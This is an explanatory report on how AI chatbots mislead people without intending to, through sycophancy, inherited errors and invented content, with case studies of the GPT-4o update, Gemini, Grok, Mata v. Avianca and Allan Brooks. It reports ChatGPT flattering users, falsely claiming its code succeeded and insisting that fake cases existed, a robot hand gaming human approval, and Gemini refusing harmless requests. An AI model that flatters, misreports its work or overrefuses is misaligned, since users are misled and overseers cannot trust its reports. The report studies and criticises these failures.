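# How AI systems mislead people without intending to: installed dispositions, learned world models and invented content

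## How an AI answer is made, and three ways it can mislead

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes its answers using a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and produces one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Much of what chatbots write is correct, but some of it is false, and the false sentences read just like the true ones. A person can therefore leave a conversation with a false belief even though nobody, and nothing in the software, was trying to mislead them.

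Such errors have at least three sources. An *installed disposition* is a habit of answering that the developer put into the model, on purpose or by accident. The best known is sycophancy, agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts warrant. The *learned world model* is the picture of reality that the model absorbed from human writing, including that writing's errors and gaps. *Invention* is specific content, such as a date or a book title, that the model makes up and no source supports. People usually call invention "hallucination" when the model presents it as fact, though some authors use that word for any false output.

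Published lists only partly match this division. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes misleading output that a developer trained or configured into a system from misleading output caused by an inaccurate world model. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) has separate headings for sycophancy and for imitation of common mistakes in the training data. None of these four categories fits a made-up date well.

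This report does not cover strategic deception, in which a system misleads people because their false belief would serve one of its goals. It also does not cover people using AI to deceive others.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his grandfather invented the folding pruning saw, and asks for the tool's history. In fact, the grandfather only sold such saws. Gardening books credit a famous toolmaker with the original blade, but they are also wrong, having copied one another for decades. The chatbot replies that the grandfather did invent the saw, that he built on the famous toolmaker's blade, and that he received a United States patent in 1931, and it gives the patent number. The chatbot wrongly agrees about the grandfather because of an installed disposition, repeats the books' error about the toolmaker from its learned world model, and invents the patent and its number.

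### Pretraining

In the first stage, pretraining, developers give the model the opening of a document and train it to predict what comes next. The document may be a book, a news article, a piece of code or a web forum conversation, according to *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this process takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is called the base model.

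Predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge. Marks and colleagues point out that a model needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. Models learn facts about history in the same way, and a model that predicts gardening books well has to reproduce what they contain.

The model also learns the false toolmaker this way, because it is trained to predict the text, without checking it against the facts about the saw. If nearly every book names him, his name is the correct prediction, and training strengthens it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers filter their data to remove harmful content and duplicates and to improve the coverage of different topics. Those filters would do little about an inconspicuous mistake in the history of garden tools that reputable books repeat. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) assume in *Why Language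 Models Hallucinate* that any large body of training text contains errors and half-truths. They also argue that a model would produce some errors even if the text were flawless, which matters more for the patent number than for the toolmaker.

A base model is awkward to use. Asked for the capital of France, it might continue with "What's the capital of Germany?", because lists of such questions are common on the internet. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how researchers got around this. They laid the text out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and stopped where the assistant's reply should begin, so that the most likely continuation was an answer.

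### Post-training

The later stages of training, called post-training, shape how the model behaves towards users. OpenAI set the pattern in early 2022 with InstructGPT. It first trained the model on example chat sessions written by people. It then hired 40 contractors to rank alternative answers by how well they fitted its guidelines for a good assistant, and trained the model to give answers like those ranked highly. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Usually, the developer trains a separate "reward model" on people's comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

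People tend to like correct answers, so preference and truth mostly agree. They differ where the person doing the ranking cannot check the facts, or where the facts are unwelcome. For example, a contractor might compare two replies to the man with the saw, one congratulating him on a remarkable family legacy and the other telling him that there is no evidence for his story. The contractor knows nothing about the grandfather and may well find the first reply nicer. Many such choices, on all sorts of subjects, could teach a model to go along with what users tell it. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) reports that scholars and engineers are discussing this explanation, in which maximising human preference favours agreeableness over accuracy. The paper reports no measurements of its own on the point, so the explanation needs support from experiments.

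Some training rewards correctness directly. In mathematics and programming, developers can check answers automatically and reward only those that pass, but they have no automatic check for claims about, for example, a stranger's grandfather.

Companies also train their models towards written principles. Anthropic has published a "constitution" for Claude and uses Claude itself to generate training material from it, including sample conversations and rankings of possible responses. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, includes default rules on honesty and avoiding sycophancy. Because these documents record what a company intends, they let outsiders tell a deliberate habit from an accident. Both companies acknowledge that accidents happen. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training "can inadvertently teach behavior inconsistent with the Model Spec",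 and Anthropic asks readers to keep in mind the gap between its intention and reality. Neither company gains anything by admitting this, so there is little reason to doubt it.

Post-training can also correct errors from the earlier stage. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which RLHF and related methods reduced false output, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. It is less clear whether these methods ever correct an error as obscure as the one about the toolmaker.

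### The system prompt

A developer can install a habit without any training. The software inserts a block of standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message, and most users never see it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the prompt is meant to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours.

System prompts can include quite specific instructions about caveats. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor and found a new instruction to keep disclaimers and caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer. Many readers will welcome that, but it also pushes the model to shorten caveats such as "I could not confirm that your grandfather held a patent." A 2024 prompt, published on Anthropic's Chinese-language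 documentation page *Claude Opus 3 系统提示*, went further and told the model to leave out a caveat if the information was likely to appear on the internet many times. That rule treats repetition as a sign of truth, so it would let the model repeat, without a caveat, a mistake that gardening books have copied for decades.

System prompts also carry facts. Willison quotes one for Claude Opus 5 that includes a notice about export controls, an event later than the model's training data. According to the prompt, Claude has this information "only from this notice". If such a notice contained a mistake, Claude would repeat it in its answers. An operator, meaning a business that builds its own product on the model, can even instruct the model to say something false. Anthropic reported that, in some circumstances, its model Mythos 5.1 follows such system prompts more often than recent Claude models do.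 This report covers cases where an operator sincerely believes a false claim about its own product, but not cases where an operator knowingly uses AI to deceive people.

Outsiders can read only some of these instructions. Anthropic publishes only the version that applies to some chats with web search turned off. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 where an unlisted rule came from, it described further blocks of text that the software adds for each feature in use. A model could invent an account of its own instructions, but here the company's page supports the main point.

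### Sampling one answer among many

When the man presses "send", the software joins the system prompt, his message and a marker that opens the assistant's turn into one long text. The model continues that text, and on one view the assistant is a character that the model plays. The model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, called a *token*. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The answer the man reads is one of many that the model could have produced from the same question.

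Often the draw hardly matters. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on one word. But if the model is giving the number of a patent that wasn't in the training text, the draw determines the digits. The training text fixes only the form of the number (seven digits, for a patent of 1931), so whatever digits are drawn will look right.

Kalai and colleagues give a similar real example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and a year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

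Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of answering "I don't know" because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most of these tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain. If Kalai and colleagues are right, the sources are less separate than the definitions suggest. The digits of the patent number come from sampling, but the model's readiness to supply digits at all is partly a disposition that developers trained in.

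One of these sources can also lead to another within a single answer, because each token, once drawn, becomes part of the text that the model continues. Understanding AI describes this effect over long conversations, where one sycophantic reply makes a second more likely. The effect should also occur within a few sentences. Once the answer has agreed that the grandfather invented the saw, the natural continuation is an inventor's history, which would typically include patents.

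### Web search and step-by-step reasoning

Current products add web search and reasoning to this process. With web search, the software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. With reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before replying.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates reasoning with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. Without reasoning, a model wrongly answered "sugar cube" and explained how each line of the riddle fitted, as tidily as if the answer were correct. With reasoning, a model considered and rejected a pencil and a candle before reaching the correct answer, a coffee bean.

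A web search may not help equally with all three errors in the story of the saw. It could settle the patent number if the patent register is online and the system opens it. It might reinforce the false claim about the toolmaker, since websites repeat what the gardening books say. Finding a page that names the true inventor will help with the error about the grandfather only if the system's answer then contradicts the man who asked.

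OpenAI's figures for its 2025 models show improvement, but the error rate is still well above zero. In ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, 12.9% of GPT-4o's factual claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Reasoning alone cannot explain the drop, because o3, an earlier reasoning model, had an error rate of 12.7%. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also applies to models with search and reasoning. In its summary of that work, OpenAI concedes that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no findable answer, but adds that a model can avoid hallucinating on them by abstaining. What happened in an undocumented workshop a century ago may well be one of those questions.

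### Telling the sources apart

The man with the saw sees none of this. He has one paragraph, written in the same confident tone throughout, and he can't tell from the tone whether it is accurate. Language models have the same trouble when researchers use them to grade answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that they often mark fluent falsehoods as correct.

He could learn more by changing the question or repeating it. If he leaves out his grandfather and the credit goes to somebody else, the first answer probably just repeated what he had suggested. If he asks ten times and gets ten different patent numbers, the numbers are made up, but if the same toolmaker appears every time, the name probably comes from a printed source. Consistency doesn't prove that, however. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered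 2 or 3 every time. The word has one D, and the model is unlikely to have learned otherwise from its training text.

Audits apply the same method to thousands of questions. They can show what triggers an error, but not which stage of training produced it. Documented cases establish that an error happened and how it harmed someone, but they seldom reveal the cause, because companies disclose little about how they build their models. The best evidence about causes comes from experiments that change one stage of training and keep the rest fixed, though the findings apply to commercial models only as far as the altered model resembles them. Mathematical work can show which errors must follow from a given way of training, if its assumptions hold. Conceptual argument has the narrower role of settling what it means to mislead without intending to.

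A false statement misleads people only if they believe it. Only experiments with users can show whether they do, and only records of real use can show how often such situations arise. Testing remedies can also help identify causes. For example, if access to a patent register stopped the system from making up numbers but not from agreeing about the grandfather, that would be good evidence that the two errors have different sources.

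## Documented cases

Six incidents between 2023 and 2025 are documented well enough for outsiders to say something about the cause. In three, a company explained itself under public pressure. The evidence for the other three is a pair of badly scanned papers, a court file and the transcript of one man's conversations.

### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, shortly after OpenAI changed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, users began to complain that the chatbot praised them too much. One user, pretending to have an eating disorder, wrote of embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which takes the example from Bloomberg, ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." That sentence can't be fact-checked, but the judgement behind it, that starving oneself is an achievement, is false.

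According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

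According to the longer account, OpenAI scores each answer during reinforcement learning by several reward signals, including whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight of each signal shapes the resulting model. The April update added a new signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The clicks probably increased the sycophancy, because users, like the contractor comparing replies about the pruning saw, sometimes favour the more agreeable reply.

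OpenAI tested the model before release, and the results were mostly good. But none of the tests it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec discourages it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released it. The trial could hardly have caught the sycophancy, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like sycophantic answers.

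Post-training almost certainly caused the change, since the excess sycophancy arrived with a newly trained version and OpenAI responded by restoring the old one. It is less certain which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report running the same update without the feedback clicks, which would have been the obvious check. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let problems such as hallucination block a launch. Until then, it had mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress.

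### Gemini and Grok

A developer can also install a habit on purpose and misjudge where it will apply. Google did this with Gemini in 2024, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have done it with Grok in 2025. The two failures have much in common, although Gemini's critics came mostly from the political right and Grok's mostly from the left.

Google added a picture generator to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reports that within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that it seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google then switched off pictures of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, described two faults in *Gemini image generation got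 it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog may well want variety, but the tuning didn't allow for requests where variety is plainly wrong. Second, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

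Raghavan adds that hallucinations are a known challenge with all language models. The word "hallucination" does not fit the pictures of soldiers very well, because they kept going wrong in the same direction, unlike the digits of an invented patent number. This is what one would expect from an installed habit. He does not explain whether "tuning" meant further training or instructions that the software added to users' requests, so it is unclear at which stage the habit was installed.

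On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on Elon Musk's social network, X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes the claim as false. One of the questions came from a baseball podcast that wanted a shortstop's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI blamed a single edit to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the edit broke its policies and, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), that it had bypassed the review process for prompt changes. It promised further checks. Grok's system prompts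 later appeared on GitHub, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

In an exchange reported by CNBC and cited by eWeek, Grok denied that anyone had programmed it to give answers promoting "white genocide" or similar conspiracies. xAI may already have removed the edit by then, so the denial could have been true of the current prompt but would not be evidence about the earlier one. Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that month, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not said whether the edit caused that too.

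In July Grok called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI itself had instructed Grok, in the system prompt, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed that directive on Tuesday 8 July. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content, and that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. If he is right, the system prompt weakened a restraint and the toxic content came from the learned world model. Hall is inferring this from outside xAI, though the timing fits. The episode probably gave few readers a false belief, so it is better evidence of how an instruction can have unintended effects than of how people are misled.

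Google's tuning and xAI's July directive both led to output involving Nazis, though neither mentioned them and both sound harmless in the abstract. This happened because a standing instruction applies to every request, including those its writers never considered. The May edit, by contrast, named its topic. Whether it belongs in this report depends on a motive that is not public. Grok passed on an error if the person who made the edit believed the claim, but otherwise someone was using an AI system to deceive people.

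### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The term "vegetative electron microscopy" is an error that didn't come from any developer's instructions. Scientists use several kinds of electron microscopy, including scanning electron microscopy, but no vegetative kind exists. The phrase seems to have arisen twice, by unrelated accidents. In the 1950s the journal *Bacteriological Reviews* printed two papers in double columns. When someone digitised them decades later, the process joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. In 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

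A Russian chemist who hunts for fraudulent papers under a pseudonym noticed the phrase in 2022 and told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan with the same hobby. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Magazinov pointed to a two-column paper from 1959 as the possible origin. He guessed that an AI model had picked up the phrase from a faulty scan of that paper and repeated it in machine-written text, which was then plagiarised in other papers.

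In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), three researchers at Queensland University of Technology, describe how they tested this guess. They could not search the training text of commercial models, because companies keep it secret, so they gave each model a snippet of the old papers and checked whether it continued with the nonsense phrase or with something sensible. GPT-2 and BERT, two early models, did not produce the phrase. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, produced it consistently. In one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations were all the nonsense phrase. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

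That placed the contamination between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The researchers then compared developers' disclosures about their models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a vast public collection of web pages. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its GPT-3 paper. Their conclusion is an inference, and nobody has published the page that introduced the phrase into GPT-3's training data.

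The tests support the first half of Magazinov's theory, though Freethink goes further and concludes that the team has "seemingly proven" him right. A model from 2020 that finishes a sentence from the 1950s with this phrase has very probably learned it from the faulty scan. The inference is weaker for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, because people were discussing the phrase online by then. The snippets also don't test whether a model would recommend the technique to a chemist, which is different from finishing an old sentence.

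The second half, that chatbots spread the phrase into new papers, is still a plausible guess. Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase in April 2025, but the two Iranian ones came out before GPT-3. Retraction Watch also reports that one retracted paper matched an advertisement selling authorship, so ordinary copying among fraudsters may explain part of the spread.

The phrase fooled reviewers and editors at several journals, or at least they let it through. When Retraction Watch asked about a paper on bacterial cellulose, the publisher, Elsevier, replied that the editor-in-chief accepted the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Magazinov pointed out that bacterial cellulose is not a vegetative structure, and Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

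A couple of bad scans may have been enough to cause this error, unlike the one about the toolmaker, presumably because little else in the training text continues those sentences. Removing the phrase is also awkward because, as Snoswell and colleagues note, a simple keyword filter would delete articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense, including their own.

### Mata v. Avianca

Unlike the microscope error, which came from a faulty page, the court decisions that ChatGPT supplied in *Mata v. Avianca* had no original. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governed his claim. Steven Schwartz, who did the legal work for Mata, wanted precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. His firm's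 research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family and thought was "a super search engine".

In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge Castel (2023) reproduces much of the exchange, including Schwartz's prompts. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. ChatGPT replied that the answer depends on the country where the plaintiff sues, then stated that bankruptcy does pause the limit, without citing a case. He asked for supporting case law, then for specific holdings, then for more cases, and ChatGPT produced something each time. He put the results into a brief, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed on 1 March 2023. Six of the decisions in the brief did not exist.

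The six invented decisions looked like real ones. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* had a docket number, a page reference and a panel of three real judges, though one of them sits on a different court of appeals. The docket number and page reference each belong to another case. The text begins as a claim over one man's death, turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and cites several other decisions that don't exist. Another of the six cites itself as a precedent. As with the saw's patent number, the model had learned the form from training but invented the details.

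Castel's order doesn't examine how ChatGPT works, and it didn't need to. But the clerk of the appeals court confirmed that no party called Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010, which makes it very unlikely that the model was repeating someone else's mistake. The prompts suggest that a disposition also played a part. At that stage, Schwartz kept asking for support without asking whether any existed, and a model more inclined to answer "I know of none" would have spared him. When he later asked whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT answered that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the standard legal databases.

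How far ChatGPT misled him is open to doubt. He testified that he "just never thought it could be made up", but he had looked for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, and Avianca's lawyers had written that they could not locate most of the cases. He still helped to file excerpts from the fakes when the court demanded copies. His explanation also changed between May, when he said he had trusted ChatGPT because of its assurances, and June, when he said the same assurances had confirmed his suspicions. Castel found bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the truth soon after Avianca's objection.

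Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) set a modest penalty of $5,000 and made the law firm jointly liable. According to the summary in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), the lawyers also had to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. Many lawyers have filed invented citations since, and the section on real use gives counts.

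### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from outside Toronto, kept trying to check what ChatGPT told him and got nowhere for three weeks, whereas Schwartz could have cleared up his misunderstanding with an afternoon in a law library. On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number. By the end of the month he had spent 300 hours talking to it and believed that they had found a new mathematics that could break the internet's encryption and power a levitation beam. He later gave reporters his entire chat history. The New York Times' *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* draws on more than 3,000 pages of it, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT over a million. The newspaper disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, but its account quotes the transcript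 closely.

ChatGPT began by flattering Brooks. When he remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed too flat, it called the observation "incredibly insightful". It called a vague idea of his about numbers and time "revolutionary". Brooks, who hadn't finished high school, found this hard to believe and asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". He asked for such reality checks more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him every time.

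Praise alone did not convince Brooks, and he wanted proof. ChatGPT first wrote real computer programs to attack standard encryption. They made little progress, but it then falsely reported success. It also told him that it could keep working while he slept, which it could not do, and that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". Brooks could not judge the programs. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at the formulas and the code for The New York Times and was not persuaded. He said that the work mixed technical terms with informal uses of the same words, and that long, polished replies in numbered lists can make a chatbot's output look rigorous.

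ChatGPT praised Brooks's ideas, and its made-up results gave him a reason to believe the praise despite his scepticism. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript, compared chatbots to improvising actors who keep adding to a scene, and thought that ChatGPT's new memory of earlier chats might make this tendency worse. The learned world model may have contributed the plot. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, speculated that chatbots pick up the pacing of thrillers and film scripts from their training text. Nobody has tested either suggestion on this transcript, although researchers have built mathematical models of conversations that spiral in this way.

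All this happened after OpenAI had withdrawn the April update. Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o removed the excess that users had complained about, but evidently not the underlying tendency.

A second chatbot helped Brooks stop believing in his discovery. None of the experts he had written to would confirm it, and ChatGPT still insisted that the work was sound, so he described it to Google's Gemini, which he used at his job. Gemini put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He took this back to ChatGPT, which conceded after a long exchange that the work was not sound.

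To check whether Gemini was more honest than ChatGPT, The New York Times gave excerpts from Brooks's ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and asked each to write the next reply. Both models answered much as ChatGPT had, whichever point in the conversation they started from. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Gemini had earlier recognized the story as false because Brooks presented all of it in one message, with no prior conversation. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, but it suggests that the accumulated conversation was the main cause, more than one company's training. It also suggests a simple precaution, which is to put the claim to a chatbot that has not seen the earlier conversation.

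Brooks may have been unusually vulnerable. He slept little, skipped meals and used cannabis. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but his own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he has since sued OpenAI, alleging that its product caused the spiral and destroyed his reputation. If the case goes to trial, OpenAI may have to disclose more about the model than it has so far.

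### How cases come to light

These cases are known because someone noticed each error and had a reason to object. Avianca's lawyers were paid to look up the other side's citations, and Magazinov searches for odd phrases as a pastime. Brooks posted his story on Reddit, where reporters found him. The Vikings and the baseball replies were absurd enough for anyone to spot. A wrong date in a school essay, or mild praise for a mediocre business plan, would probably never be recorded. Tracing methods have the same weakness. Freethink points out that the one that led to Common Crawl works only for errors that somebody already knows about.

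Documented cases can't show how often an error happens. Most reports of delusional conversations in 2025 involved ChatGPT, but according to The New York Times, it had 700 million weekly users while its competitors had tens of millions. ChatGPT would have accounted for most of the reports even if every chatbot were equally risky.

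## Conceptual arguments: misleading without intent

ChatGPT assured Steven Schwartz that an invented court decision was real. If a colleague had knowingly told him the same falsehood, Schwartz could have called that person a liar. The right word for a program that makes the same false claim is less obvious. The choice matters in practice because each candidate implies a different account of what went wrong and how far to trust the program's next answer.

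### Can a system deceive without intending to?

In ordinary usage, deceiving someone means misleading them on purpose. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan titled their 1977 article "The Intent to Deceive", and Thomas Carson's *Lying and Deception* (2010) requires a deceiver to cause a false belief intentionally. The survey *AI Deception* (2023), by Park, Goldstein and colleagues, gives the traditional definition of lying, in which a liar says something he believes to be false because he intends the listener to believe it.

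By this standard, the chatbot that answered the man with the saw deceived him only if it has beliefs and intentions. The survey argues that it might have both. Functionalists hold that a belief or a goal is whatever plays the right role in a system, whether it is made of neurons or computer chips. Some would say that a chatbot has a goal if that goal best explains its behaviour. Others also require internal representations with particular features, and it is an open question whether language models have them.

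Park and his co-authors avoid this dispute by leaving intention out of their definition. They say a system deceives people if it systematically causes false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth. For example, a manufacturer's bathroom scales might vary slightly from batch to batch, and the company might keep making whichever batch sells best. After some years, all the scales could read two kilos low because customers prefer them that way, although nobody at the company decided on it. These scales deceive people in the survey's sense because selection for sales produced the false readings, whereas a stopped clock doesn't because it is only broken.

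The survey describes a real case similar to the scales. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, while a person watched through a camera and approved the attempts that looked successful. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be holding the ball. The person's approval reinforced this behavior, even though the system was not explicitly aware of the person.

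Sycophancy fits the definition well, since training for approval can pull answers away from the truth. The survey also counts the repetition of common mistakes, because a model trained to predict text is optimised to imitate it rather than to describe the world accurately. It leaves out what it calls confabulations, which would include the saw's patent number, because they don't involve systematic manipulation. That exclusion is hard to defend, because a model that predicts text will produce numbers that look like patent numbers as systematically as it produces the wrong toolmaker's name, even if the particular digits are accidental.

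Later work has both broadened and narrowed the definition of deception. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that they follow the 2023 definition, but they drop the clause about an outcome other than the truth, so any output that systematically causes or maintains false beliefs counts, including made-up citations. A 2025 survey that shares the 2023 paper's main title, *AI Deception*, defines it more narrowly, as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system itself. The answer about the saw contains three deceptions under the broad definition and perhaps none under the narrow one. A headline saying that AI systems "deceive" their users could therefore refer to anything from a wrong date to a plot. "Misleading" is a safer word because it describes only the effect on the reader.

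### Truthfulness and honesty

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up what a system says, what it believes and what is the case. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties that keep these apart. For every statement S:

- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Honest:** if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- **Undeluded:** if the system believes S, then S is true.

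A system that is both honest and undeluded is also truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Every false statement therefore comes either from a false belief or from stating something without believing it.

If language models have beliefs at all, the error about the toolmaker is a false belief. But a model that would give a different patent number on each attempt can hardly believe any of them. Stating a number it doesn't believe is strictly dishonest, though unlike a liar, the model doesn't believe the number is false either. The claim about the grandfather could be of either kind, because the model may have believed the man or merely gone along with him.

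A system that believes nothing and says nothing has all three properties, so Evans and colleagues want developers to also aim for a system that states what is true when asked.

Some researchers would hold AI systems to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, because outsiders can check a statement against the facts but cannot easily find out what a model believes. A developer could evade an honesty rule by building a model that is hard to interpret. The rule might even encourage false beliefs, since a system that gains from a falsehood can satisfy the rule by believing it. In a large system, there may also be no single part that is responsible for a falsehood. For example, when a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false, we might say that the company lied even though she did not.

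Nobody can be perfectly truthful, so they propose a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. The patent number would surely count, but the claim about the toolmaker probably would not, because all the books agreed and the system had no reason to doubt them. The system had only the man's word for the story about his grandfather, so presenting it as established was negligent. It could safely have written "if your grandfather did invent it".

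The standard does not cover true statements that mislead. Evans and colleagues would like systems to avoid these too, but think that aim is too vague to enforce. One remedy they suggest is asking the system whether a trusted third party would judge its statement misleading. This works only if the system answers such questions truthfully, which ChatGPT did not do when Allan Brooks asked it for reality checks.

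### "Bullshit", "lies" and "guesses"

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. Unlike a liar, a bullshitter does not have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's explanation that such a speaker misrepresents what he is doing, though he may not deceive us about the facts or even about his own beliefs.

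Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied this idea to ChatGPT. In *Correction* (2024), a note amending their article, they say they are not confident that chatbots have any intentions, but their main argument does not require any. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. Any intentions it does have reflect its design, and it was designed to produce convincing text. Either way, it is indifferent to truth, which is enough for what they call soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT may meet this condition too, because it imitates someone with something to say.

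Hicks and colleagues object to the term "hallucination" because it suggests faulty perception and makes false output sound like a malfunction. They are right that the same process produces both true and false sentences.

Their premise about design is weaker because it describes a base model better than a current product. Developers now reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, and measure how often their products state falsehoods. Training therefore takes truth into account, even if the model itself may not care about it. Indifference to truth also fails to explain why some errors all go in the same direction, as they did in Gemini's pictures of soldiers.

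In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) contends that the argument has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. He also says that talk of bullshit is counterproductive in education, where it undermines efforts to reduce the harm that these tools do. The point about education is a reason to use a different word in the classroom, but it does not show that the description is false.

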